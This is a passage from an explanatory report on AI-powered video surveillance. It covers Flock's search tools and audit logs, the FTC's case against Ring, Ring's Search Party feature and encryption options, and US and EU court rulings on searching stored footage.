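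Searches by description would make it harder to spot officers misusing the system for private reasons. Looking up the same plate 300 times leaves an obvious pattern, but an officer tracking someone by clothing would type "red coat" on Monday and "green jumper" on Tuesday, and each entry would look like a search for a different person.

The logs have also become less informative. In December 2025, according to van Pelt, Flock told customers that it was removing officers' names, the plates they searched and their written reasons from audit logs, to protect investigations and officers' safety. In February 2026, the logs also lost the column showing how many devices each search covered. Flock's concern has some basis, because a public log that includes plate numbers can tip off a suspect or expose a victim. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction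 Error* describes one such exposure. But reporters found the two Florida officers through patterns in log data, and removing data makes such patterns harder for anyone outside the police to find. Thomas still wrote in April 2026 that every search is "permanently logged and auditable".

### What Flock changed in 2026

In August 2026, after dozens of cities and agencies had ended their relationships with Flock, the company announced several changes that customers must adopt by 1 January 2027. Rankin and Lauer reported the details, and the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* assessed each change.

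| Change | The ACLU's assessment |
|---|---|
| Flock keeps data for 7 days by default instead of 30, and longer if it is evidence in a case | Possibly a step forward, but 48 hours would be better, and the exception could swallow the rule |
| Every search needs a code from the department's case records | Officers easily got round earlier requirements to give a reason |
| All police customers must use a tool that flags abnormal searches and locks the user out until a review | Sensible, but nobody independent has tested the tool |
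| Each customer chooses the offences for which outside agencies can search its data | Flock tried this before, and officers could just enter an acceptable reason |

The shorter retention period is the most reliable of these because it doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Flock says about 90% of searches take place within a week of the recording, so police lose little. If the limit also covers video, it would reduce false matches to descriptions. With steady foot traffic, a seven-day archive contains about 23% as many passers-by as a 30-day one, and proportionally fewer strangers who happen to fit a description. But departments can choose a longer period, and Flock hasn't made clear how much a case number preserves. If it preserves everything a search returns, police would keep pictures of those strangers too.

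The ACLU may be too dismissive of the case codes. It points out that officers could once enter "hehehe" as a reason and still get results. A code from the department's records is harder to invent if Flock's software checks that the case exists. It would at least add a step to searches like the loitering ones, most of which had no case number, but it wouldn't stop an officer from attaching a private search to a real case. The choice of offences seems the weakest change, because a city that blocks immigration searches still relies on the outside officer to admit that the search is about immigration.

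Flock argues that departments identified more misuse once they had its tool for flagging abnormal searches. The ACLU replies that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. The French trial had the same gap, since its operators counted false alerts but not missed events. An evaluator could estimate how much misuse the tool catches by planting fake stalking searches in a department's log, including some that use descriptions instead of plates, and counting how many it flags.

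A lawyer at the Institute for Justice called the changes "window dressing" because police officers would still decide whom to search for without asking a judge. Chuck Wexler, who heads a police research organisation, thought a balance was possible but more likely to come from departments' own policies than from Flock.

### From descriptions to behaviour

WIRED reported in August 2026 that Flock had also built OS Investigate, a tool that can search for people and vehicles by their patterns of movement, without a plate, a name or a crime to start from. It can connect vehicle scans with case files and arrest records, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. The reporters worked from code exposed through Flock's login pages, and this code showed the search forms but not the checks on Flock's servers. The code is good evidence of what Flock designed,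 but not of how well the tool works or how many departments have it.

Intelligence services already search video this way, according to a Financial Times article that the security specialist Schneier (2026) quotes in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*. Their older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, much like the fixed label sets on home cameras. With the new tools, officers can type descriptions such as two men handing a bag to each other, a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times, or a person who has changed clothes more than once in a day. A European official whose country uses the technology in its cities said, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects".

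Searching for someone who changes clothes goes beyond anything Flock says FreeForm can do. The software would have to recognise the person by something other than clothing, such as their face or build, or follow them without a break from camera to camera. Changing a shirt would then no longer keep someone out of the results, and could even add them, because the search looks for people who change clothes.

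The official gave no error rates. Software is surely better at recognising a handover now than it was in NIST's 2020 test. But people in a city hand each other bags all day, so even a perfect search would mostly return pairs carrying shopping.

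## Who can open Ring's recordings: staff, neighbours, police and encryption

Home cameras record more private places than the police, business and campus cameras that Flock's customers search, and their owners may not realise that other people can watch the recordings. Ring stores recordings on its own servers, and its software has to decode the pictures to label or search them, so anyone at the company who can use that access can also watch the video. Hackers have got in with customers' own passwords, neighbours can trigger a search of each other's cameras, and police can get recordings from Ring as well as from the owner.

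### Staff, contractors and hackers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, sued Ring in May 2023. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, whatever their job, could open every customer's videos until September 2017. An engineer working on a floodlight camera, for example, could watch recordings from customers' bedrooms. Ring stored the videos unencrypted, and until July 2017 nothing prevented staff from downloading and sharing them.

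Ring's staff and contractors viewed some of the recordings to label people and objects in them, and Ring used the labels to train its algorithms. Before December 2017, Ring's terms mentioned only a right to use recordings to improve and develop products, in the middle of a long legal text. The FTC argued that customers couldn't have known from this that hundreds of strangers had access to their videos.

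Some staff viewed recordings for no business purpose. Between June and August 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, choosing cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. Ring tightened its rules in stages, but the FTC listed further cases.

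| Ring's new rule | What the FTC said happened later |
|---|---|
| September 2017: customer-service agents need the customer's consent | In January 2018, an employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings |
| February 2018: engineers need a business reason | In May 2018, an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings |
| February 2019: most staff need the customer's consent | Until September 2019, an employee watched people through Ring devices he had given them, according to a whistleblower |

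Ring learned of these cases only because people reported them. It had no basic monitoring of staff access before February 2019, so the FTC thought it highly likely that many more had gone unnoticed.

Hackers used a simpler method called credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from one website on another. It works when people reuse passwords. Ring did little to slow this down. In April 2019 a security researcher told the company that he had guessed his own password after 1,000 tries without being detected. Between January 2019 and March 2020, attackers broke into the accounts of about 55,000 US customers. Some attackers shouted racist slurs at children and threatened families through the cameras.

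Hackers took control of 55,000 Ring customers' accounts. According to the FTC's complaint, in at least 910 of them the hackers went further, such as by viewing videos, live streams or profiles, which affected about 1,250 devices. The FTC's press release gave the impression that this had happened in all 55,000. About 40% of the 1,250 devices were models that Ring sold for indoor use, although these made up a small part of its range.

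### What the settlement required

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court approved the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) on 16 June 2023. Ring had to pay $5.8 million, and the FTC later sent customers more than $5.6 million in 117,044 payments, an average of about $48.

The order also required Ring to delete three kinds of data:

- recordings from before March 2018 that staff had reviewed and annotated for research and development
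- face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from images of faces) collected before the same date
- models and algorithms developed even partly from those annotated recordings

Deleting the models matters because a trained model retains patterns from the recordings after they are deleted. If Ring had deleted only the recordings, it would have kept most of their commercial value. The order exempted models that were technically infeasible to delete, but Ring's chief executive had to explain under oath why they couldn't be deleted. The order didn't cover old recordings that nobody had annotated.

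For 20 years, Ring's staff may watch private recordings only for a few reasons, such as a legal order, suspected illegal activity, preventing harm, or the owner's express consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Ring must also log each time an employee opens a recording. These limits apply to people watching videos, so Ring's software can still analyse recordings for search and written descriptions.

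Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems "well before the FTC began its inquiry", according to ITPro's *Amazon's Ring agrees to $5.8m settlement over alleged use of its cameras* (2023). The dates in the complaint partly support this, since Ring had restricted most staff access by early 2019. But it began restricting access only after an employee happened to discover what a colleague was doing, and protection against password attacks remained weak until 2020.

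### Search Party: a neighbour's lost dog

Ring launched Search Party in October 2025. Ring's *Keeping your community safe with Search Party* describes how it works for dogs. A neighbour posts a picture of a missing dog in the Ring app and starts a search. Software looks for similar dogs in recordings from nearby outdoor cameras. If it finds a possible match, it sends the camera's owner the clip and the picture of the missing dog. The owner can share the clip or ignore the alert. The search ends after a few hours unless the neighbour confirms that the dog is still missing.

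A similar feature, Fire Watch, looks for smoke and flames when Watch Duty, a non-profit that monitors wildfires, reports a fire nearby. Ring warns that Fire Watch can miss fires and report ones that don't exist.

Both features are on by default. Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now* explains that a report of a missing dog or a fire starts a scan of every available camera in the neighbourhood without asking each owner. Ring's assurance that "nothing is shared automatically" is correct, but it applies to what happens after the scan. Owners who don't want their recordings scanned have to turn the setting off, for the whole account or for individual cameras.

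Ring claims that the feature reunites about one lost dog a day with its owner, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Julie Castle, who runs an animal charity that partners with Ring, told AARP that around 70% of lost dogs stay within a few blocks of home, which is where neighbours' cameras are. Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, said there had been no efficient way to find lost dogs before AI. These claims are plausible, but the number of reunions doesn't show how many searches failed or how many of the dogs would have come home anyway.

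The software can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 300 nearby cameras record 1,500 clips of dogs during a search, and the missing dog is in two of them. If the software finds both but also wrongly matches 1% of the rest, it alerts two neighbours who have useful information and about 15 who don't. That precision of about 12% is acceptable here because those 15 only have to glance at a picture of the wrong dog.

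The main fear about Search Party is that it could be used to find people with the same precision, which would be much more dangerous. EFF pointed out that Ring already recognises faces through Familiar Faces and could combine this with neighbourhood searches. Ring might not need faces, because its text search already finds visitors by their clothes on one owner's cameras, and Flock's FreeForm does the same across many cameras. To search a neighbourhood for a man in a red coat, Ring would mainly have to change its rules about what a neighbour can look for.

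Soon after the launch, Siminoff told employees in an email that Ring had introduced the feature "first for finding dogs", according to 404 Media's *Leaked Email Suggests Ring Plans to Expand 'Search Party' Surveillance Beyond Dogs*. He added that this or similar features would expand to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". The email is good evidence that Siminoff had more than dogs in mind, but it doesn't show that Ring has built a search for people.

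If Ring did, letting camera owners decide what to share would protect the owners but not the people in the video. A passer-by would have no say in whether software searched for them or whether a stranger passed on the clip. Visitors already make this complaint about Familiar Faces in a class action filed in 2026, which alleges that Ring collects their facial biometrics without consent, as Hale (2026) reported in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*.

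### The Super Bowl advertisement and the Flock plan

In February 2026 Ring ran a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, which showed cameras across a neighbourhood tracking a lost dog. Many viewers found it sinister, and some wrote that they would turn the feature off, according to *Amazon's Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026). Senator Edward Markey, a long-standing critic of Ring, urged Amazon to drop Familiar Faces.

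Within days, Ring and Flock cancelled a plan they had announced the year before. It would have let police using Flock's software ask Ring owners for recordings, which owners could choose whether to share. The plan was unrelated to Search Party, but the advertisement drew attention to both. Ring said the link would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". That may be true, but given the timing, the public reaction probably played a part too.

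The link never went live, and both companies said Flock had received no videos from Ring customers. Senator Markey's office (2026) welcomed the decision as an important step. It had little practical effect because police had never used the link. Ring kept Search Party and its partnership with Axon, another police-technology company. The reaction may have hurt Flock more than Ring. Fortune (2026) reported that the advertisement had made millions of people wary of Flock's cameras, even though it showed only Ring's technology.

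### Requests, legal orders and emergencies

Police can get a home recording in several ways, and the owner doesn't always have a choice.

| Route | Who decides | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| A clip posted on Ring's Neighbors app | The owner | Not post it |
| A Community Request in the app | The owner | Refuse, or hide all such requests |
| A legal order to the owner | A court, usually | Comply, or challenge the order |
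| A legal order to Ring | A court, usually | Use end-to-end encryption beforehand |
| An emergency request to Ring | Ring | Use end-to-end encryption beforehand |

A Community Request goes to Ring users in the area of an incident. It resembles Request for Assistance, an older tool that Ring closed in 2024. Community Requests come through Axon's evidence system, according to Mozilla's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*. Consumer Reports says more than 2,600 police departments and more than 620 fire departments partner with Ring. Police can't use the partnership to watch live video or control cameras. But once owners share a clip, they can't control how long the police keep it or who else sees it.

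Ring reserves the right to give police a recording without a warrant or the owner's consent when it judges that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Mozilla reports that Amazon disclosed doing so 11 times in one year. That is a very small number for a company with so many cameras, but it excludes recordings that Ring handed over under legal orders. The number of partner departments, 2,600, doesn't measure how often police obtain recordings either, because a department can join without ever obtaining one.

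Courts also limit when police may search stored footage at all, but those limits don't stop Ring from holding it.

### The Guthrie doorbell and what deletion means

Owners can limit what police can obtain by keeping recordings for less time. Subscribers' videos stay on Ring's servers for 180 days by default, and the owner can shorten this to as little as one day, but only for new recordings. Mozilla found that Ring's privacy policy allows deleted recordings to remain on its servers for up to 72 hours, although Siminoff has claimed that the company deletes footage from them in "real time".

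Video can survive even when its owner can't access it. In early 2026, someone abducted Nancy Guthrie from her home in Tucson, Arizona. She had a Google Nest doorbell but no paid subscription, and the camera was disconnected during the abduction. Mozilla's review reports that investigators still recovered footage from "residual data located in backend systems". They released images of a masked, armed suspect at her door.

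It is unclear from the phrase "residual data" what Google's systems had done with the video. They might have marked it for deletion without yet overwriting it, or kept a temporary copy made during processing. In many storage systems, deleting a file first removes only the reference to it, and the contents remain until new data replaces them. The recovery shows that a provider may still have video from a user who has no subscription, and so no archive to look through. One case isn't enough to establish how often such recovery is possible or how long Google keeps such data.

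It is also a strong argument for the other side, because few people would wish those images had been unrecoverable. If Guthrie's camera had used end-to-end encryption, investigators with the same residual data would also have needed the key from one of her devices or from a backup.

### What end-to-end encryption protects

Ring's ordinary encryption protects video on its way to the cloud and in storage. Outsiders who steal the stored files can't read them, but Ring can because it holds the keys. With end-to-end encryption, which Ring has offered since 2021, only the owner's devices hold the keys. Ring's technical paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) explains the current design.

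The camera and the owner's phone share a secret from which both can calculate the same keys. Each key comes from the one above it through a key derivation function, written here as f:

day key = f(root key, day)

hour key = f(day key, hour)

five-minute key = f(hour key, interval)

The camera encrypts each frame with the current five-minute key, so it uses 288 keys a day. A thief who got one of these keys could decrypt five minutes of video from one camera. The thief couldn't use it to work out the hour key, because the function that derives it from the hour key is practically impossible to reverse. The phone can calculate any key it needs, so the owner can jump to any point in a recording.

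With end-to-end encryption, Ring's staff can't watch the footage because Ring never receives a key. A hacker with a stolen password would also need one of the owner's devices or a way to recover the keys. Police who serve a legal order on Ring get files that Ring can't decrypt. They can still serve an order on the owner, but the owner then knows about it.

Even with encryption on, Ring stores the time of each recording, and timestamps alone can show when people usually leave the house. Encryption does not cover clips the owner shares or recordings made before the owner switched it on. Mozilla notes that new customers start with a free trial of Ring's AI features, so Ring may process some of their video before they find the encryption setting.

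The greater drawback of end-to-end encryption is that it disables some features. Consumer Reports lists person detection, face recognition, text search and shared accounts among them. It also lists continuous recording, but that now keeps working, according to Ring's August 2026 paper. The labelling features stop because they run on Ring's servers, which then receive only encrypted pictures.

### TAKE: keys that Ring deletes after a day

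In August 2026 Ring announced a compromise called Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE, and began introducing it in September. It will become the default for all customers, and end-to-end encryption will remain an option.

Under TAKE, Ring receives a copy of the keys and holds it in a secure enclave, an isolated part of a server that is meant to release data only under set conditions. Ring can use the keys for 24 hours to run the features active on the account, and then it permanently deletes its copy. If the owner later uses a feature that needs an older video, the Ring app temporarily shares that video's key with Ring for that task.

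Deleting a key is a good way to deal with residual data. If fragments of a video remain on a server for months, Ring cannot read them without the key. The owner loses nothing, because the phone still has its own copy of the key.

The protection is weakest on the first day, when it depends on the enclave and its rules, both of which Amazon controls. Ring says the enclave releases keys only for active features. Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* and other reports predict that TAKE will reduce what the company can hand over. It should be most effective against slow requests, such as a warrant that arrives two weeks after a burglary. It does less to prevent access in an emergency, when police want the recording within hours.

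Older cameras leave another gap. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, newer models encrypt video with the changing keys inside the camera, but video from older ones is encrypted this way only when it reaches the cloud. Recovery can also weaken the protection. Compatible cameras under TAKE store a recovery key by default, and an owner with a new phone can restore access by standing near the camera. Because a doorbell is outside the house, an ex-partner who could still log in to the account might be able to do the same from the path. The owner can turn this recovery option off.

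The descriptions and search indexes that Ring's software produces during the first day matter as much as the video keys. A description such as "a woman arrives with a suitcase" can reveal a lot without the video, and an index can show which clips contain a person in a red coat. If Ring keeps these in a form it can read, deleting the keys doesn't remove that information.

Two groups that have long criticised Ring disagree about TAKE. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE* calls it "a big security improvement" and a victory for campaigners. Writing for EFF in *Cold TAKE*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) say it might add a "speed bump" but falls far short of the privacy people should demand. Fight for the Future is right that TAKE improves on Ring's old default, but EFF was considering whether Ring can still access the video, which it can for a day.

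Ring's default protection probably matters more than its strongest option. When Ring offered two-factor authentication as an option in 2019, fewer than 2% of customers turned it on. If similarly few turn on end-to-end encryption, a weaker protection that covers everyone will keep far more video away from Ring's staff. Unfortunately, owners have to choose between the two because of where Ring runs its software.

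### Labelling at home before encryption

Apple's HomeKit Secure Video avoids much of the problem by labelling video in the home before it goes to the cloud. A hub, either an Apple TV or a HomePod speaker, does the labelling, and other companies make the cameras.

| Step | Ring with TAKE | Ring with end-to-end encryption | HomeKit Secure Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Ring's cloud decodes the clip | No person label | The home hub decodes the clip |
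| Storage | Ring can unlock the clip for 24 hours | Ring can't unlock it | Apple can't unlock it |
| Watching a week later | The app lends Ring a key to prepare the clip, then the phone decrypts it | The phone decrypts it | The owner's device decrypts it |

Owners still get alerts for people, packages, animals and vehicles, according to Consumer Reports, so a system can offer a fixed set of labels with end-to-end encryption. The hub and the camera both handle viewable video, so someone who takes control of either could still watch. Police could also still demand recordings from the owner. The owner needs both an iPhone and the hub. For people who want full control, Consumer Reports suggests cameras that store everything locally, though a burglar who steals the storage device also takes the evidence.

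Text search is harder to provide than a few alerts, but it doesn't require the cloud to have access to unencrypted images. The hub could calculate an embedding for each sampled frame, then encrypt the embeddings along with the video. To search, the owner's phone would download and decrypt the embeddings, convert the typed words into an embedding and compare them. It would then fetch only the matching clips.

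The amount of data is manageable. If a camera records 30 clips a day and the hub samples 10 frames from each, 180 days of recordings produce 54,000 embeddings. If each embedding has 512 two-byte numbers, the whole index takes up about 55 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Comparing a query with all of them takes about 28 million multiplications, which a phone can do in well under a second.

Producing the embeddings takes the most computing power, because the hub has to run an image model on every clip. It would also have to process the archive again whenever the company changed the model. Written descriptions like Gemini's need much more computing power, and a model small enough for a cheap hub would probably make more mistakes. A company that runs everything in its own cloud can improve accuracy by using a larger model, and can update it for all customers at once. These are reasons of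 cost and convenience, though, since search is compatible with end-to-end encryption as long as the owner's devices do the analysis.

However, this kind of encryption would not settle the argument about Search Party. A neighbour's app could send a picture of a lost dog to every hub on the street, and each hub could check its own recordings and alert its owner. No company would see the video, but the hubs could just as easily search for a person, such as a man in a red coat.

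## When courts treat searching stored footage as an intrusion

The law restricts who may search stored footage, in addition to the technical limits set by designs such as the home hub. Courts disagree about whether police need more justification to search an archive than they needed to record it.

### From being seen to being found

The argument for treating a search as an intrusion in its own right goes like this:

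1. Being seen in public is ordinary, and being filmed there does little harm by itself.
2. Finding one person again in months of footage used to take more work than anyone would pay for.
3. Indexing the footage removes most of that work.
4. So searching an archive can invade someone's privacy even if filming them did not.

In 2019 Stanley wrote that people's recorded movements were still largely "practically obscure" because video had become cheap to collect but not to analyse. The phrase comes from a 1989 Supreme Court case about criminal records. The Court let the FBI withhold a compiled file from journalists, even though much of its content was already public in scattered courthouses.

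By 2025, Stanley put the cost of analysing video with Google's Gemini at roughly 10 cents per hour of footage. A hundred cameras recording around the clock for 30 days produce 72,000 hours of video, which Gemini could analyse for about $7,200. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 36 years to watch it all, or four and a half at eight times normal speed. The software's results can also serve as an index for later searches, whereas the person would have to rewatch the footage for each new suspect.

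One objection is that if no single sighting is private, it isn't obvious how a collection of them can be. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone-location records, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two should invade their privacy when an officer following them for as long would not. One answer is that a collection supports conclusions that a single sighting doesn't. A clip of a woman entering a clinic could show a patient, a visitor or a plumber, but clips of her entering on twelve consecutive Tuesdays probably show a patient. An officer who followed her for three months would learn the same thing, but police have enough officers to do that to very few people.

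That answer relies on the cost of the work, and a critic can reply that people have no right to privacy that existed only because police were short of time. Detectives have also long watched footage by hand after serious crimes, so a murder suspect loses little when software does it faster. But the cost discouraged searches for trivial reasons. Nobody would have paid officers to go through thousands of hours of video because someone lingered at a stop sign, which is the kind of reason that now appears in Flock's logs.

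Someone still has to check what indexing returns, because the software makes mistakes. Stanley's 2025 paper quotes a test of one security product in which some results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Still, checking 50 clips takes minutes. The mistakes also do little to protect anyone's privacy, since they add strangers to the results.

The most serious objection is that searchable footage does a lot of good. Police in Norfolk, Virginia, have used Flock's plate readers to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles leaving the scene of violent crimes, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). The local public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported that law enforcement officials also credit the cameras with lowering homicide rates, though those rates change for many reasons.

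Footage can clear people too. In 2003 Los Angeles police arrested Juan Catalan for a murder committed three months earlier. He said he had been at a baseball game, and his lawyer found him in unused footage that a television comedy crew had shot at the stadium. Catalan spent more than five months in jail before a judge freed him.

A search of stored footage can be an intrusion despite these benefits. Searching a house can also find a missing child or clear an innocent person, and police still usually need a warrant. But the benefits do make a ban on searching footage a bad remedy. They also make it important who has access, because the police can usually search their own archive and the accused can't.

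### Five US rulings

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government. Under the test courts mostly use, police carry out a "search" when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. For a search, they usually need a warrant, which a judge should grant only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime.

| Case | What police used | A search? | Status in December 2026 |
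|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Supreme Court, 2018 | Records of a phone's location | Yes | Binding nationwide |
| Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, Fourth Circuit, 2021 | Stored aerial pictures of Baltimore | Yes | Binding in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas |
| Tuggle, Seventh Circuit, 2021 | Cameras on poles outside a house | No | The Supreme Court declined to review it in 2022, and Chatrie did not overrule it |
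| Schmidt, federal trial court, January 2026 | 176 plate-reading cameras in Norfolk | No | On appeal to the Fourth Circuit |
| Chatrie, Supreme Court, June 2026 | Google's records of phone locations | Yes | Binding nationwide, with the validity of the warrant sent back to the Fourth Circuit |

Police who suspected Timothy Carpenter of a series of shop robberies obtained 12,898 records of where his phone had been, about 101 a day, without a warrant. The Supreme Court ruled that getting even seven days of such records was a search, because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It stressed that the phone companies kept these records on everyone, so police could trace the past movements of someone they had only just begun to suspect. The Court also said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Carpenter's conviction stood because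 an appeals court found that the police had relied in good faith on the law as it was then.

In Baltimore, a police contractor flew planes that photographed about 90% of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day and kept the pictures for 45 days. People and cars appeared only as blurred dots, but a closely divided Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that looking up people's movements in the pictures without a warrant was unconstitutional. Police could follow a dot and use other evidence to work out whom it represented. The ruling matters for searches by clothing because it means a system can intrude without recognizing faces or even showing them. The city had ended the flights before the ruling.

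Travis Tuggle lost a similar argument three weeks later. Federal agents investigating a drug ring in Illinois had put cameras on poles near his house and recorded the front of it for about 18 months. The Seventh Circuit was uneasy about how long the recording lasted but held that it was not a search. The court reasoned that anyone on the street could have seen what the cameras recorded, and that they covered one place, not everywhere Tuggle went. The agents had also chosen the house before they began recording, so they couldn't look up the past of anyone they liked.

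A city-wide video archive falls between these cases. Each camera shows only one place, as in Tuggle's case, but the system records everyone before police have a suspect, as the phone companies and the Baltimore planes did.

### How many sightings are too many

The judge in Norfolk had to decide how much of a person's life such a system captures. Two drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, had sued over the city's Flock cameras, which stand in 75 clusters across 66 square miles. In four and a half months, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. Both cars were among the 5% that the system recorded most often.

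The drivers could challenge the collection and storage of the pictures but not the searches, because police had never looked up their cars outside the lawsuit. This rule makes searches hard to challenge, because only people whom police have looked up can do so, and they may not find out unless prosecutors charge them.

The judge then concluded that Norfolk's system didn't capture the whole of anyone's movements. The cameras got a full match for each driver's plate two or three times a day on average, so the 21-day archive held about 42 to 63 sightings of each. On days with several sightings, they were typically miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Carpenter's phone had recorded 30 to 50 times as many locations a day. The judge compared Norfolk's system to looking at the Baltimore pictures through a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it. The judge said the system did not yet cross the line,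 but might if Norfolk put a camera on every street corner.

Five months later, Chatrie weakened this reasoning. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police got a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 meters of it. Google provided anonymous data on 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of them, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search. Six of the nine justices concluded that it was a search, though Gorsuch did so by treating the records as Chatrie's property. The majority wrote that choosing a short extract does little to reduce the intrusion when police can take it from an "all-encompassing database".

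On that view, the number of sightings a search returns is the wrong test. However, the majority also distinguished Chatrie's case from older rulings about cars on public roads, because a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices. Street cameras don't follow people into such places, which is Norfolk's best remaining argument. That argument is weaker in the Fourth Circuit than elsewhere, because the Baltimore planes also recorded only what people did outdoors. The appeal may therefore depend on whether 75 clusters of cameras make a database "all-encompassing", given that the cameras record daily commuters far more often than people who rarely drive.

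Trial judges have split on this question. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence in October 2026 because a deputy had looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plates. The search returned a month of data with more than 50 sightings in several states. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and allowed evidence from a plate search, saying the system gives a snapshot of a car on a public road. The number of sightings in Hill's case is within the range for the Norfolk drivers, so the judges disagree about the law more than about how much the cameras record. Flock expects a higher court to overturn Hill's ruling.

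None of these rulings decided whether typing "man in a red coat" into a video archive counts as a search. Querying footage from one shop's cameras probably would not, by the reasoning in Tuggle's case. Following the man across a city would be more like the Baltimore case, provided the software could reliably recognise him from one camera to the next. The owner of a home camera may have better protection for recordings on a company's servers, because the Chatrie majority compared location records to emails and photographs that users reasonably regard as their own. That reasoning would not protect someone who walked past the camera.

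### European rules on home cameras and behaviour

European data-protection law covers every use of personal data, including recording, storing and retrieving it, whether or not that use counts as a search. It applies to companies and individuals as well as public bodies. It exempts purely personal or household activities, so it applies to a home camera only if the camera's use falls outside that exemption.

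František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera after repeated attacks on his family and house. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged its legality. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a camera covering even part of a public space falls outside the household exemption in data-protection law. The ruling didn't ban such cameras, and the Court added that the law can take into account an owner's interest in protecting their family and property. The current data-protection regulation keeps the exemption, and the ruling still guides its interpretation.

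An English county court applied similar rules to Ring devices in Fairhurst v Woodard in 2021. Mary Fairhurst complained that her neighbour Jon Woodard's cameras recorded her movements and conversations, and that he had misled her about them. The judge found harassment and breaches of data-protection law. She accepted that the doorbell could film people passing by to prevent crime, a legitimate purpose, but ruled that it picked up sound from too far away. She also found a camera overlooking the driveway unlawful. The case shows how a judge may weigh these interests, but a county court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

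Both cases were about recording footage, not searching it. But searching is also a use of data, so an owner whose camera covers the pavement would need a lawful reason both to film the street and to search the footage for a particular neighbour. This would be hard to enforce because the neighbour would rarely know about the search.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much stricter about identifying people than about labelling what they do. Biometric identification software establishes who someone is by comparing features such as their face or gait with a database. The Act bans police from using it live in public places, with exceptions for some serious crimes and missing people. When police use it to search stored footage for a particular suspect, they need authorisation from a court or similar authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a suspect. The Act classes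 such searches as high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

A coat isn't a feature of someone's body, so a search for a man in a red coat would probably not need this authorisation, even if it led police to the same man. The Act also has no general ban on recognising behaviour. Labels such as "person running" or "abandoned object" mostly fall outside its strict rules, so France could write its own law for the Olympic trial.

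The Act defines emotion recognition to include inferring intentions from biometric data, but its explanatory text excludes merely detecting a visible gesture or movement. Software that reports a customer putting a bottle in a bag therefore probably doesn't count, but software that infers from fidgeting that a customer intends to steal might. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

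### A warrant for each query

A warrant rule would require police to convince a judge before searching an archive. This would restore some of the effort that indexing removed, but only for police. The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a company or neighbour from searching footage they control, and the FTC had to use consumer-protection law against Ring.

The rule would also greatly reduce the number of searches. Norfolk police ran about 230,000 searches over two years, or 315 a day. If a judge spent ten minutes on each warrant application, reviewing them would take more than 52 hours a day. A more workable rule would require a warrant to reconstruct someone's past movements but not to receive a live alert about a stolen car. Police could also search without a warrant in an emergency, an exception that Chatrie left in place.

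Searches by description raise a further problem because a warrant has to specify what police may search for. In the earlier made-up example, the description of a man in a black T-shirt and shorts fitted 25,000 of 2 million people. If the judge limits the search to one street during an hour when 800 people passed, the description fits about 10 of them. The limits on place and time would therefore protect more people than the description does.

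In a separate opinion in Chatrie, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson criticised the warrant for letting officers decide, after the first results, whose data to examine more closely. They had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even then, the data showed some people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital. With a tool like Flock's, officers run the search themselves and no company employee is there to object, so a good warrant would have to say how they may narrow the results.

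### Deleting footage sooner

Virginia cut the retention period for plate-reader data from 30 days to 21 in July 2025. At the Norfolk drivers' rate of two or three sightings a day, that reduced the stored sightings of each driver from 60–90 to 42–63. A seven-day limit, like the default Flock is introducing, would reduce them to 14–21. Shorter retention addresses the Chatrie majority's concern better than limiting each search does, because it shrinks the database police can search. But it doesn't affect data that officers have already downloaded.

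Deleting footage early means that some evidence disappears before anyone knows it matters. Police applied for the Chatrie warrant 25 days after the robbery, so a 21-day limit would have been too short. Catalan was arrested three months after the murder, and a suspect in his position would find that ordinary camera footage had been deleted long before. Courts or lawmakers could reduce this harm by letting police, victims and accused people ask for footage from a particular place and time to be preserved, with a judge deciding later who may search it. But someone who doesn't yet know they are a suspect can't ask in time.

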